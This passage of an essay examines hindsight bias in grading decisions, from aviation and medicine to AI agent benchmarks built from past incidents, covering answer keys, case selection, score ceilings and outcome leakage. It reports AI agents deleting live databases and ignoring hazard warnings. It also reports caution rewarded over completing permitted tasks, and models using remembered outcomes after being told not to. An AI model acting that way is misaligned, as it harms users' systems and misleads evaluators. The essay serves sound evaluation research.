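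The doctors kept the management plans they favoured but read the case differently once they heard how it ended. Those who heard about a homicide began to stress parts of the patient's letter about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who heard about a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the risk to others. Those who heard that nothing had gone wrong viewed the original management plan far more favourably. Doctors also became less sure of their own plans when the ending was not what they expected.

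These results are preliminary (n = 10) and come from an analysis of themes in the discussions, so they don't measure the size of the effect. The facilitators had also asked the doctors to talk about risk, which may have made them look for danger from the start. Still, the doctors in the homicide groups did what Dekker accuses investigators of doing, with a file they had already read. If graders behave the same way, asking them what they would have done won't reveal the bias, because learning the outcome can change how they judge someone else's choice without changing what they would have chosen themselves.

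### Prevention and accountability

One objection to this critique is that preventing accidents requires asking what would have stopped the last one. The investigation of Flight 1549 shows how such a counterfactual can be useful. The crew completed about a third of a three-page checklist that Airbus had designed for engine failures above 20,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that they would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude, and recommended that manufacturers produce one. Dekker accepts that counterfactuals can help investigators find countermeasures, but objects to using them to explain what people did.

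Some counterfactuals can reduce hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) describes an illustrative training exercise in which a medical student and a nursing student treat a patient who is getting worse. The medical student keeps his only helper at the bedside, and the patient's heart stops. Afterwards everyone agrees that he should have sent for help earlier. Motavalli and Nestel report that trainees often apply this lesson by calling for help at any sign of deterioration, and worry that these trainees have learned to manage simulations rather than patients.

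They suggest explaining how the same early treatment could have led to a recovery. They say this kind of exercise is the only strategy that experiments have consistently found to reduce hindsight bias, and that two or three alternatives are enough because struggling to think of more can make the bias worse. Thinking "the patient might have recovered anyway" makes the ending seem less inevitable, but thinking "he could have called earlier" tends to make the mistake seem more obvious.

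The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Dekker argues that people's actions must make sense to them at the time, or they would not take them. But that applies to careless decisions too. A pilot who skips a check to get home sooner has a reason for doing so. The principle helps explain decisions, but it can't separate good ones from bad ones. An AI agent can usually supply some reason for what it did, so it would pass almost any case graded only on whether the choice made sense to it.

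Accident investigators can leave discipline to others, but people testing an AI have to grade its decisions. The NTSB's treatment of Sullenberger's airspeed suggests how to grade a decision while accounting for the circumstances. Sullenberger believed he had kept to the best gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was below it for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed in the last 200 feet. The NTSB found that this contributed to the fuselage damage. It also found that he was overloaded, and that the ground-proximity alerts had suppressed the low-speed warning. The NTSB recorded a shortfall against a standard that existed before the flight, and separately considered how realistic it was to meet it.

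### Would a competent peer have done the same?

Safety specialists answer the accountability objection more directly with the substitution test. The psychologist James Reason popularised it in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, drawing on work by Neil Johnston. Investigators imagine someone with similar training and experience in the person's place, seeing events as they unfolded. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves little, and investigators should look at the equipment, training or rules. If the replacement would probably have acted differently, there may be a case for holding the person responsible, unless poor training or selection explains the difference.

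The Toulouse simulations included a test close to a substitution test. Airbus had certified the aircraft for ditching on the assumption that it would descend onto the water at about half a degree below horizontal. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees. In 11 of 12 valid simulator attempts, pilots aiming for the certified angle came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique achieved a shallow enough angle. The NTSB then criticised US regulators for approving the certification without checking whether pilots could meet its assumptions with no engine thrust. The briefing undermines the results of the attempts to reach an airport, but not this one, because advance warning should have made the task easier and most pilots still missed the target.

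In most investigations, reviewers only imagine the substitution, usually after learning about the accident, so their answer can be affected by the same bias the test is supposed to control. The Rotterdam supervisors who marked trainee doctors were experienced colleagues, and they still gave lower marks when the patient did badly. A reviewer who says "I would have noticed that" may sincerely overestimate what was noticeable. Hiding the outcome helps, although a request to review a decision already hints that something went wrong.

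The substitution test also excuses mistakes that everyone in a profession makes, and with AI agents it is unclear who counts as a peer. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models on their cockpit tasks, and the best completed 72.6% of its runs without missing a goal or breaking a safety rule. In the failed runs they examined from four of the models, some of the same mistaken reasons appeared in more than one model. These reasons were plausible as general aviation knowledge but contradicted the handbook for the specific aircraft. If the peers are other AI models, the test could excuse these errors, but a pilot trained on that aircraft would probably recognise them without knowing how the flight ended.

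## Which choices does a test built from incidents reward?

An AI agent's score on a test built from past incidents depends on which answers the designer counts as correct and which cases the designer includes. Either decision can favour choices that look right only to someone who knows the outcome. Designers have based answer keys on the fix that later worked, the action that would have prevented the harm, what the professionals did, expert judgment, and facts the agent could have found by looking. Some of these keys depend heavily on the outcome and others hardly at all.

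### Keys taken from the ending

The simplest answer key is the repair that ended the incident. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, gave a small language model a case in which 45% of login requests began failing after an update to version 2.4.0. The key was "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool", and a program scored correctness by counting how many of the key's words appeared in the answer. All 348 trials used this one case.

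Rolling back was probably the right call on that evidence, because the failures followed a deployment. But with only one case, an agent that recommended a rollback after every alert would score as well as one that had read the evidence. Answers such as "investigate" and "check logs" get zero for specificity, which penalises an agent for seeking more evidence before it acts. Counting words is also a crude measure of correctness, since the advice "do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 until you verify database connection pool" would get full marks for containing every word of the key. Drammeh does not discuss hindsight when explaining the scoring.

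*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests whether AI models understand physical danger. A language model wrote its scenarios from US emergency-department injury reports. To create the answer key for the video part, five people watched each short AI-generated clip and marked the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. A model does well if its answer is close to theirs.

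The raters had seen the accident, so their answer key records when it became too late to help. A careful observer might have had good reason to step in much earlier, and a robot that waited until the last moment would need to know that the injury was coming. Jindal and colleagues do not discuss hindsight bias. They dropped clips on which the raters' times varied too much, so they kept only those on which people who knew the ending agreed.

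Some tests have no answer key for the agent's choice and only check whether harm occurred. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt 96 reported incidents in which an agent had done something like delete a company's live database. After each run, a program checks the final state of the simulated system to see whether the harm happened again. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of these runs.

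That is a sensible way to measure how dangerous an agent is, but it groups very different decisions together. To find out why the harm happened, Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful runs just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, with one change to what it had read. In 53 runs, a warning about the hazard at least halved the rate of harm whether it came early or late, and they concluded that the agent had never seen the hazard. In another 42, the model usually took the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it. Ignoring a warning is a much worse decision than missing a hazard nobody pointed out, but the final state is equally bad in both cases.

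Whether missing the hazard was reasonable depends on how easily the agent could have found it. In the rebuilt database case, an agent that wipes the data by running the tests could have learned from a project file that they run on the live database. It is less clear that agents could have known better when they treated empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud as real copies, since the placeholders passed the user's own check. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in every run.

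### Keys taken from professionals and experts

The outcome can't influence an answer key based on what the professionals did at the time, because they acted before it happened. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *RealICU* that benchmarks built on hospital databases usually use this kind of key, but they object that it rewards imitating the professionals, including their mistakes. When senior physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded actions from intensive care, they rated 72% as best practice, 22% as acceptable and 5% as potentially harmful.

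RealICU uses hindsight deliberately. The AI system sees a patient's record up to a certain half-hour, while at least two of five senior physicians label that half-hour after reviewing the whole stay. They record how the patient is doing, which problems are urgent, what staff should do and what they should avoid. Shen and colleagues argue that the best action often becomes clear only afterwards, and they want other fields to adopt the method. They do not list hindsight bias among its limitations.

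RealICU is right that clinicians' actions make a poor answer key, but its alternative also has a serious problem. An antibiotic may turn out to have been unnecessary even though starting it was right on the evidence at the time. RealICU partly guards against this by requiring each label to cite evidence already in the record at that point. But Fischhoff's readers all had the same passage, and knowing the ending still changed which facts they thought were important.

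The physicians agreed closely, with reliability between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the task. This doesn't rule out hindsight bias, since they had all seen the same outcomes. No comparison group labelled the cases without the later record, so we can't tell how many labels would have been different. The 5% figure for harmful actions has the same weakness.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, wrote their grading criteria using only the patient evidence available at each decision point. Their benchmark covers 941 decision points in the care of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat. Three specialists first agreed on what good care requires at each stage, such as diagnosis or follow-up. With help from a language model, the team then turned these requirements into criteria for each patient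 "without consulting the completed longitudinal record". They left out cases that nobody could grade without later information.

An answer key like this can count excessive caution as a fault. Zhang and colleagues criticise one answer for recommending a pause in radiotherapy without establishing that treatment was under way or that a pause was justified. Hindsight could still have affected their choice of decision points, because they worked from complete patient histories, but that is a smaller problem than letting the outcome influence the grading criteria.

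Aviation has two other ways to avoid judging decisions by their known outcomes. For *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of software that helps pilots choose where to divert, researchers based a scenario on NTSB incident reports and asked a focus group of pilots how they would decide and why. They note that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong, so an answer key with one correct airport would often be misleading.

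Yuan and colleagues graded their cockpit tests against the aircraft's handbook. According to the handbook, once an electrical fire is out, a pilot who needs power should switch certain systems back on, including cabin heat and the standby battery. Three of the four models they examined left some of these systems off in some runs because there had just been a fire. Those runs would probably have passed if they had been graded only on whether the fire returned.

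### Facts the agent could have found

An agent can also make a bad decision because it didn't look for evidence it could have found. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, test for this with MIRAGE, which has 750 tasks in content moderation, shop refunds and Wikipedia editing. The first page an agent sees often suggests the wrong action, and the decisive evidence is on another page. For example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checks the customer's order history. The correct answers depend on facts that exist when the agent decides, so later events can't change them.

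MIRAGE also includes false alarms, such as Wikipedia edits that an automatic moderator flagged even though they follow the site's policies, so an agent that punishes everything loses marks. Acceptable alternatives earn 0.8 of a point. When passing the case to a human counts as one, an agent that does so loses 0.2 of a point, however long the human review would take.

Hindsight can still affect the designer's judgment of what was easy to find. Someone who knows which page holds the evidence may overestimate how obvious it was to look there, so Dekker's distinction between available and observable data applies here too. Misleading first impressions are also probably more common in MIRAGE than in ordinary moderation, so the tasks may reward agents for distrusting what they see first. Sakib and colleagues do not present their key as a response to hindsight bias, though it avoids much of the problem.

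Their results suggest that grading only the final choice can be misleading. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and subject area, agents scored higher for their decisions than for their reasoning. On the moderation tasks, Qwen-3 235B scored 77% for decisions and 30% for reasoning. It probably made many of its correct decisions without relying much on the evidence that justified them.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to security. The team, at Amazon Web Services, turned 129 patterns from real incident records into 794 simulated cases, 475 of them attacks and 319 harmless. They know which cases are attacks because they staged the activity themselves. Security engineers also removed any finding that an investigator couldn't reasonably get from the available logs, which helps protect against hindsight bias.

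When an original incident behind SIR-Bench had been a false alarm, Begimher and colleagues replayed it as a real attack. They built the harmless cases separately, from activity such as routine administration, and made sure an investigation would reveal clear evidence that the activity was harmless. SIR-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can recognise harmless activity when the evidence is clear. It is less informative about how agents handle alerts that remain ambiguous after a reasonable search.

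### Choosing cases by how they ended

Even a careful answer key can't correct for a badly chosen set of cases. ASIMOV-2.0 shows how much the choice matters, because its text and video parts both start from injury reports but contain very different shares of safe cases. In the text part, raters judged that only 6 of 319 scenarios carried no risk of injury, so a model that never answered "no injury" would lose at most 2% of the marks on that question. In the video part, 193 of 287 clips show no realistic injury, although some look risky. A model that labeled every clip dangerous would be right about a third of the time.

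Suppose that after a software update an operator receives 1,000 alerts that look alike, and 50 of them are outages. Rolling back the update causes 4 minutes of downtime, while waiting causes 30 minutes if the alert is an outage and none otherwise. Always rolling back causes 4,000 minutes of downtime in total and always waiting causes 1,500, so waiting is the better choice. Rolling back becomes better only if the chance of an outage exceeds 4/30, or about 13%.

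Suppose a test designer collects the 50 outages and counts rolling back as correct in each, because it would have prevented the harm. Always rolling back scores 100%, while always waiting, the better policy, scores 0%. This happens even though the answer key is right about what would have helped in each case.

The obvious remedy is to add quiet cases, where the alert looked the same but nothing went wrong. The table shows what happens as the designer adds them, with waiting as the correct answer in each.

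| Quiet cases added to the 50 outages | Accuracy of always rolling back | Accuracy of always waiting | Minutes lost by always rolling back | Minutes lost by always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 200 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 400 | 1,500 |
| 325 | 13% | 87% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 950 (all of them) | 5% | 95% | 4,000 | 1,500 |

With 50 quiet cases, the two policies tie on accuracy, but rolling back still looks far better if the designer adds up the minutes lost. A balanced test can therefore look fair and still strongly favour the wrong policy. Rolling back keeps its advantage until the test has 325 quiet cases. Outages then make up 50 of 375 cases, or 13%, the risk at which the two choices lose the same number of minutes on average.

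Including every quiet case doesn't fully solve the problem, because some alerts are more likely than others to be outages. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 alerts come with an extra warning sign and 32 of those are outages, while the other 900 include 18 outages. The best policy is to roll back when the sign appears and wait otherwise, which loses 940 minutes. But if the answer key is based on outcomes, this policy scores 91.4%, while always waiting scores 95%. The key counts a needless rollback and a missed outage as equally bad mistakes, although the first loses 4 minutes and the second loses 30.

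A balanced test does better in this example. If the designer draws 50 quiet cases at random, the best policy scores about 78% on average and each fixed policy scores 50%. However, this result depends on the numbers. The test keeps every outage but only one in 19 quiet alerts, so an alert with a real risk of 10% has a 68% chance of being an outage within the test. Rolling back on such an alert would usually be marked correct, although a 10% risk is too low to justify it. Reweighting the cases can correct this if the designer knows how common outages really are.

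RealICU has a version of the same problem because it balances its 94 hospital stays by outcome. Deaths are presumably much more common among them than in ordinary intensive care. But each stay has several moments to label, many of them uneventful, so the distortion is probably smaller than in a test made only of disasters.

Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by pairing nearly every rebuilt incident with a control, a copy that lacks only the hazard. Models caused harm in at most 1% of control runs, which is good evidence that the hazard caused the harm in the original. They recommend that other benchmark builders add such controls. But a count of harmful runs can't show whether an agent is too cautious, because an agent that refused to do anything would cause no harm in either version.

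The designer also has to score whether the agent finishes the job, because an agent can cause no harm while completing few tasks. Wang and colleagues measured task completion when they tested defences. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm but completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

### How high can an honest score go?

If two cases look identical at the decision point but have opposite answer keys, a system that chooses from the evidence can't reliably get both right, which limits the score it can expect. In a test with 50 outages and 50 quiet cases that all look alike, the highest expected score is 50%. If the test instead includes all 1,000 alerts, of which 50 led to outages, the highest expected score is 95%, which an agent reaches by always waiting.

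For a test with several groups of identical-looking cases, the ceiling is

ceiling = Σ w × max(p, 1 − p)

where w is the group's share of the test and p is the share of cases in that group for which rolling back is the key. The best an agent can do in each group is to give the more common answer every time. In the balanced test with the extra warning sign, this comes to the 78% that the best policy scores.

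A score well above the ceiling suggests leakage, meaning that information about the ending reached the system before it decided. Luck can explain a small excess. On 100 balanced cases that look alike, an agent that guesses at random will get 60 or more right about 3% of the time, but it will almost never get 80. The cases may also have differed in a way the designer missed, giving the agent a legitimate clue. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect the cases before accusing anyone of cheating.

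This check is useless for a test made only of outages. The same answer is correct every time, so the ceiling is 100%, and a perfect score could come from good judgment, leakage, or a habit of rolling back.

The ceiling could also explain part of the gap between two scores in RealICU. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had the record of the whole hospital stay, it matched the physicians' labels for how patients were doing with an F1 score of 0.987 (F1 combines missed labels and wrong ones, and 1 is perfect). The best system built on the same model scored 0.365 when it had only the record up to the moment being labeled. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine evidence over time.

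The agents seem to have room for improvement. The same model scored only 0.258 when it received the entire earlier record as plain text, so better handling of the same information helped. But if two patients look the same at noon and only one deteriorates by evening, physicians who know this may label them differently, and no agent could reliably match both labels. Asking other physicians to label the cases using only the earlier record would show how much of the gap comes from missing information.

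Similar cases can have opposite correct answers without causing a problem if the agent can see how the cases differ. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first version of ASIMOV, researchers asked a language model to add a statement to a safety question that would reverse the correct answer. A careful system can get both versions right. It can also do so for MIRAGE cases that look alike on the first page, provided it can reach the page that distinguishes them. The highest possible score then depends on what the agent could have found with a reasonable search, which is harder to calculate.

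### What if the harm is catastrophic?

The main objection is that caution is the right choice when the possible harm is severe enough. A test that rewards rolling back, calling a doctor or blocking an account may therefore encourage the right behavior, and in some fields it surely does.

Suppose an outage caused 200 minutes of downtime instead of 30. Rolling back would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of an outage exceeded 4/200, or 2%. The chance in the example is 5%. Always rolling back would lose 4,000 minutes and always waiting would lose 10,000, so the key for the 50 outages would be correct.

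Rolling back would be correct because of the cost, though, not because those alerts turned out to be outages. It would also be correct for the 950 quiet alerts, since nobody could tell them from the outages beforehand. A designer can check an answer key by replacing an outage with a quiet alert that looked identical at the time. If the correct answer changes to "wait", the key depends on the outcome. If it stays the same, the designer can defend it by pointing to the risk and the cost.

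The possibility of a severe outage doesn't justify caution at every level of risk. If only 1% of alerts were outages, and each outage lasted 200 minutes, waiting would lose an average of 2 minutes per alert and rolling back would lose 4. A test made only of outages would still reward rolling back as strongly as before. It can't show when an outage is too unlikely to justify rolling back, because it contains no information about how often such alerts are harmless.

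The cautious choice is also often unclear. Captain Sullenberger could have killed people by turning back or by landing on the river. In RealICU, the GPT-5.4 system that identified more of the recommended treatments also had a higher share of its suggestions flagged as potentially harmful, at 47% compared with 23% for a simpler system. Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to propose a full set of treatments before ruling out reasons to avoid them. The physicians who flagged the suggestions knew how the cases ended, so the exact rates are uncertain, but doing more is clearly not always safer in medicine.

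SIR-Bench comes closer to handling severe harm properly, because Begimher and colleagues explain why they favour caution. They give detecting attacks nine times the weight of dismissing false alarms, on the grounds that a missed attack lets an intruder stay in the system while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. An agent that flagged everything would still get a combined score of zero, because it would detect 100% of attacks but dismiss 0% of harmless alerts.

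The weighting still makes a difference. An agent that catches every attack but dismisses only half of the harmless alerts would score about 0.91, slightly more than the 0.90 for an agent that gets 90% of each right. (The printed formula swaps the two rates; these figures use the intended weighting, which closely matches the reported overall scores.) Whether that preference is right depends on how much an analyst's time and a missed attack cost, and Begimher and colleagues do not derive the factor of nine from measured costs. Their other reason for the weighting, that missed attacks are more likely to reflect shallow reasoning, concerns the agent's ability rather than the harm.

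Still, a security team that disagrees with the weight can see it and change it. The tested agent should be told the weight too. If a designer counts an outage as 200 minutes when grading but doesn't tell the agent, an agent that reasonably assumes 30 will lose marks for waiting.

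## Can the tested model tell how the case ended?

Almost every current language model has trained on accounts of US Airways Flight 1549, which report that everyone survived the landing on the Hudson. If a test replays that flight and the model chooses the river, graders can't tell from the answer alone whether it worked out the glide distance or remembered the ending. This kind of leakage can give the model a high score for judgment when it only remembered what happened.

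The tested model can learn how a case ended from the case material, from search results or from its training data. Most measurements of this problem come from medical diagnosis and forecasting, where researchers have thousands of finished cases. None of the studies below replayed accidents or software outages, so applying their numbers to tests based on such incidents is an inference.

### Case text written after the diagnosis

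Most tests of AI diagnosis use old hospital records. An agent reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations and names a diagnosis. The description usually comes from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis, most often the discharge summary. If the agent orders an examination that nobody performed at the time, a second language model, the simulator, invents a result. The simulator usually has access to the full record, including the diagnosis.

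*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) presents HINDAUDIT, an audit based on 27,489 emergency admissions to one US hospital. It separates three ways hindsight can enter a benchmark: through the diagnosis shown to the simulator, the rest of the after-the-fact record the simulator sees, and the case text the agent reads.

The researchers measured the effect of the case text by preparing several versions of the same 1,053 cases and asking four fairly small open models to choose the diagnosis from 50 categories. One version reconstructed what staff had on record when the patient arrived: the triage notes (main complaint, vital signs, pain and urgency), allergies, past illnesses and family history.

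| What the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis names |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Reconstruction of the record on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of the kind benchmarks use | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The usual defence against leakage is to remove the name of the diagnosis. Here, that lowered every score by a few points but left the gaps as wide as before. Zhu and colleagues invented an example that shows why. A 68-year-old woman's arrival record lists her complaint as weakness. The summary of the same admission mentions daily ibuprofen and two days of black, tarry stools, which together point to bleeding in the gut. A filter that looks for the name of the diagnosis would pass this summary.

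Masking can even make the problem worse. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a simple text classifier improved from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders were clues. Deleting the terms avoided this.

Style alone doesn't explain the gap, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gap also held in a replication on 1,091 other patients, for which Zhu and colleagues had set the criterion for success in advance. In that replication, accuracy was 11.1 points higher with the benchmark-style summaries than with the arrival record, and 18.1 points higher with the discharge histories. Both groups of patients came from the same hospital, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

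Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight because their reconstruction lacks the patient's own account of what happened, which a doctor in an emergency department would ask for. The database contains no notes written at that point, so the account survives only in the discharge summary. If the woman mentioned the black stools when she arrived, they are fair evidence for the model, but if the doctor included them only because later tests had found the bleeding, they are hindsight. The summary doesn't show which happened, so hindsight could account for almost all of the 14-point gap or for very little of it.

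The benchmark scores are flawed despite that uncertainty. Even if every detail was available at the bedside, somebody had to ask the right questions to get it, and a model that reads the finished summary doesn't have to do that.

Agents that could investigate for themselves depended less on the case text. Zhu and colleagues let six agents order up to eight examinations and gave them the real results. The agents averaged 30.7% when they started from the arrival record, 37.9% from the benchmark-style summary and 43.2% from the discharge history. Only two agents, which were similar in ability, swapped places in the ranking. Case text that leaks the outcome may therefore have little effect on comparisons between models but seriously inflate estimates of how well they would do in a hospital.

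Benchmark builders' greater worry about the simulator looks mostly misplaced for laboratory tests. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real results and used them to predict the diagnosis from simulated ones. Showing the simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and simulated results always pointed to the diagnosis less clearly than real ones.

One possible exception involves 175 cases of conditions that doctors usually identify from laboratory tests. In these cases, one agent scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record and diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and complaint. The fuller record seems to have made the simulator produce textbook results. With the record, the simulator turned 61% of the results that had been unexpectedly normal into the typical abnormal ones, compared with 39% without it. Zhu and colleagues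 chose this subset after the main agent test, so the result needs repeating. They also didn't test simulated scans or pathology reports, where free text offers many more ways to hint at the answer.

### Picking the facts in hindsight

A case file can help a model a lot even if every fact in it was available at the decision point, because someone who knew the outcome chose which facts to include. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) measures how much this choice helps. The main experiment used GPT-5.5 on 181 cases, and its results apply to cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record.

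In one condition, the model requested evidence piece by piece without knowing what it would find. In the other, it saw the full case except the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone.

| Evidence requests | Correct when gathering evidence | Correct with evidence picked in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
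| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Failed requests explain part of the difference. About a quarter repeated something the model already knew and 16% matched nothing in the record, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. But when Ling limited the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, that selection still reached 63.0%. Offering the model a menu of possible requests, with the results hidden, didn't help. The main problem was choosing what to ask. In 65% of cases, the model's first six requests didn't reach the fact it would have ranked first in hindsight.

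The hindsight scores are not a fair target for an agent. A model that sees all the results can pick the one scan that happened to show something, while a doctor has to order scans that may show nothing. Ling treats the hindsight condition as a reference point, not as a strategy anyone could follow. However, a test designer does something similar when condensing an incident into a page. Someone who knows that a faulty certificate caused an outage will naturally include the line about the certificate and leave out 40 others that looked just as important that morning. A model that then finds the cause has shown that it can interpret the decisive evidence, but not that it would have found that evidence itself.

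### Search results from after the cut-off

Letting the agent search for its own evidence avoids that problem, but a search engine can return pages from after the event. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the news and estimates the probability of future events. Testing it on past questions required limiting its searches to material from before a given date.

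A model might be asked, as if it were July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. If the model searches for analysis of the share price, it may find an article reporting that the price did reach $190. This can happen even if the search engine is set to exclude later articles, because it is hard to tell when a page was published and whether it has been updated since.

Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious results and checked 502 search traces by hand. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results contained later information. The true rate may be a little higher, since they found leaks in 9 (2.1%) of the 421 traces that the language model had passed as clean.

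Removing the flagged results changed the system's accuracy only slightly. Its Brier score was 0.1159 with all results included and 0.1161 without the flagged ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags only worsened the score to 0.1166.

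An incident-based test may be more vulnerable than this. An agent that reads 20 search results, each with an independent 1.65% chance of containing a leak, has a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that figure for most cases and raise it for a few. A famous incident is likely to be one of those few, because most writing about it dates from afterwards.

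### Endings the model remembers

Even if every clue is removed from the case file and all searches are blocked, the model may still remember how the case ended. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between memorising an ending and leaking it. A model has memorised an ending if it can state it when asked directly. It leaks the ending if it uses that knowledge after being told to answer as of an earlier date. Memorising is not a fault, but a model can't leak an ending from memory unless it has memorised it. For questions about a single event, the researchers therefore first check that the model knows the answer and leave out the questions where it doesn't.

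For each question x, they score leakage as follows:

- For a single event, L(x) = 1 if the answer matches a fact that became known only after the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.
- For a list of claims, L(x) = (claims that became known only after the cut-off) / (all claims).

The leakage rate for a whole set of questions is the share with L(x) above 0. Share prices need a special rule, since no forecast matches to the cent. A prediction counts as leaked if

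|predicted price − actual price| / actual price < 0.03.

Liu and colleagues compared several prompts. The simplest only set the date ("Suppose you are at…"), another also told the model not to use later information, and a third asked it to check its first answer for leaks and try again. Each cell in the table gives leakage rates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in that order.

| Task | Date only | Told to ignore later information | Asked to check its answer |
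|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year ahead | 87% / 87% / 36% | 7% / 44% / 6% | 5% / 26% / 7% |
| Date of an event one week ahead | 67% / 60% / 97% | 38% / 27% / 98% | 34% / 3% / 20% |
| Date of an event one year ahead | 12% / 28% / 86% | 4% / 2% / 72% | 4% / 4% / 4% |
| Notable papers published before a date | 82% / 66% / 78% | 86% / 81% / 77% | 81% / 40% / 39% |

Telling a model to ignore what came later works well on some tasks and not at all on others. For share prices, the lowest rates of forecasts landing within 3% of the true price may be close to what luck would produce. If forecasts made a year ahead without knowledge of the outcome missed by 35% (one standard deviation), about 7% of them would still land that close. When GPT-4o was told to ignore later events, the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, so it seems to have avoided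 the remembered price by giving wild numbers.

Failing the event questions doesn't show that a model's memory would distort a decision, such as whether to sail. The questions ask for the exact date of an event, such as a shipwreck, that hasn't happened yet on the assumed date, so the only correct response is to decline. A model that gives the date has failed to follow the cut-off, but it may have done so because the question describes the event as past.

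### Better prompts and training

The models in that comparison are old. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on similar event questions, with cut-offs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
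| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern, with more leakage when the cut-off was close to the event. In incident-based tests, the decision point often comes minutes or hours before the outcome. If leakage keeps increasing as the gap shrinks, these are the tests where models will be worst at separating what happened before the decision from what happened after it.

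Ding and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt also affects leakage. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. They conclude that a prompt can nudge a model towards an earlier date but doesn't make it check whether each fact was known by then.

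They therefore trained models to do that checking. A stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, reviewed candidate answers to questions with a cut-off date, flagged any information that became known after that date, explained why and gave a verdict. The smaller models were trained only to write these reviews, but their own answers improved too. On the event questions, average leakage fell from 76.8% to 0.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 69.8% to 5.8% for one with 14 billion. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced the rates only to 35.5% and 20.8%.

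The method also worked on versions of the prompt not used in training, with leakage of 1.0% to 4.5% on event questions. When the reviews covered only whether facts were true, and not when they became known, the benefit on Wikipedia-style questions disappeared.

These reductions are large, but a model can avoid leaking on the event questions by declining to answer, and one that declined every question would leak 0%. The Wikipedia-style questions are a harder test because the model must still state facts from before the cut-off. Leakage on those questions fell much less, from 21.8% to 14.0% for the smaller model and from 23.3% to 11.8% for the larger one. Accuracy rose slightly for both models, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to avoid answering. An agent in an incident-based test can't decline either, because it has to act on the alert.

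### Memory that doesn't show in the answer

These tests detect memory of a case when the model's output includes a fact it shouldn't have. A decision such as "roll back the update" includes no such fact, so it can depend entirely on memory and still look like a reasoned choice. One way to check for this is to examine the reasons the model gives.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's written reasons into separate claims and find out when each became public. Some claims need no search. "The Court ruled 6–3" always counts as leaked if the ruling is what the model has to predict, while "the Court has nine justices" never does. They then estimate how much each claim contributed to the prediction, using its Shapley value φ. This is the average change in the prediction when someone adds the claim to the others, over every possible order of adding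 them. Their measure is the share of the total influence that comes from leaked claims:

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i is leaked and 0 if it isn't. If a prediction rests on three claims with influences of 6, 3 and 1, and only the first is leaked, the measure is 60%, although only a third of the claims leaked.

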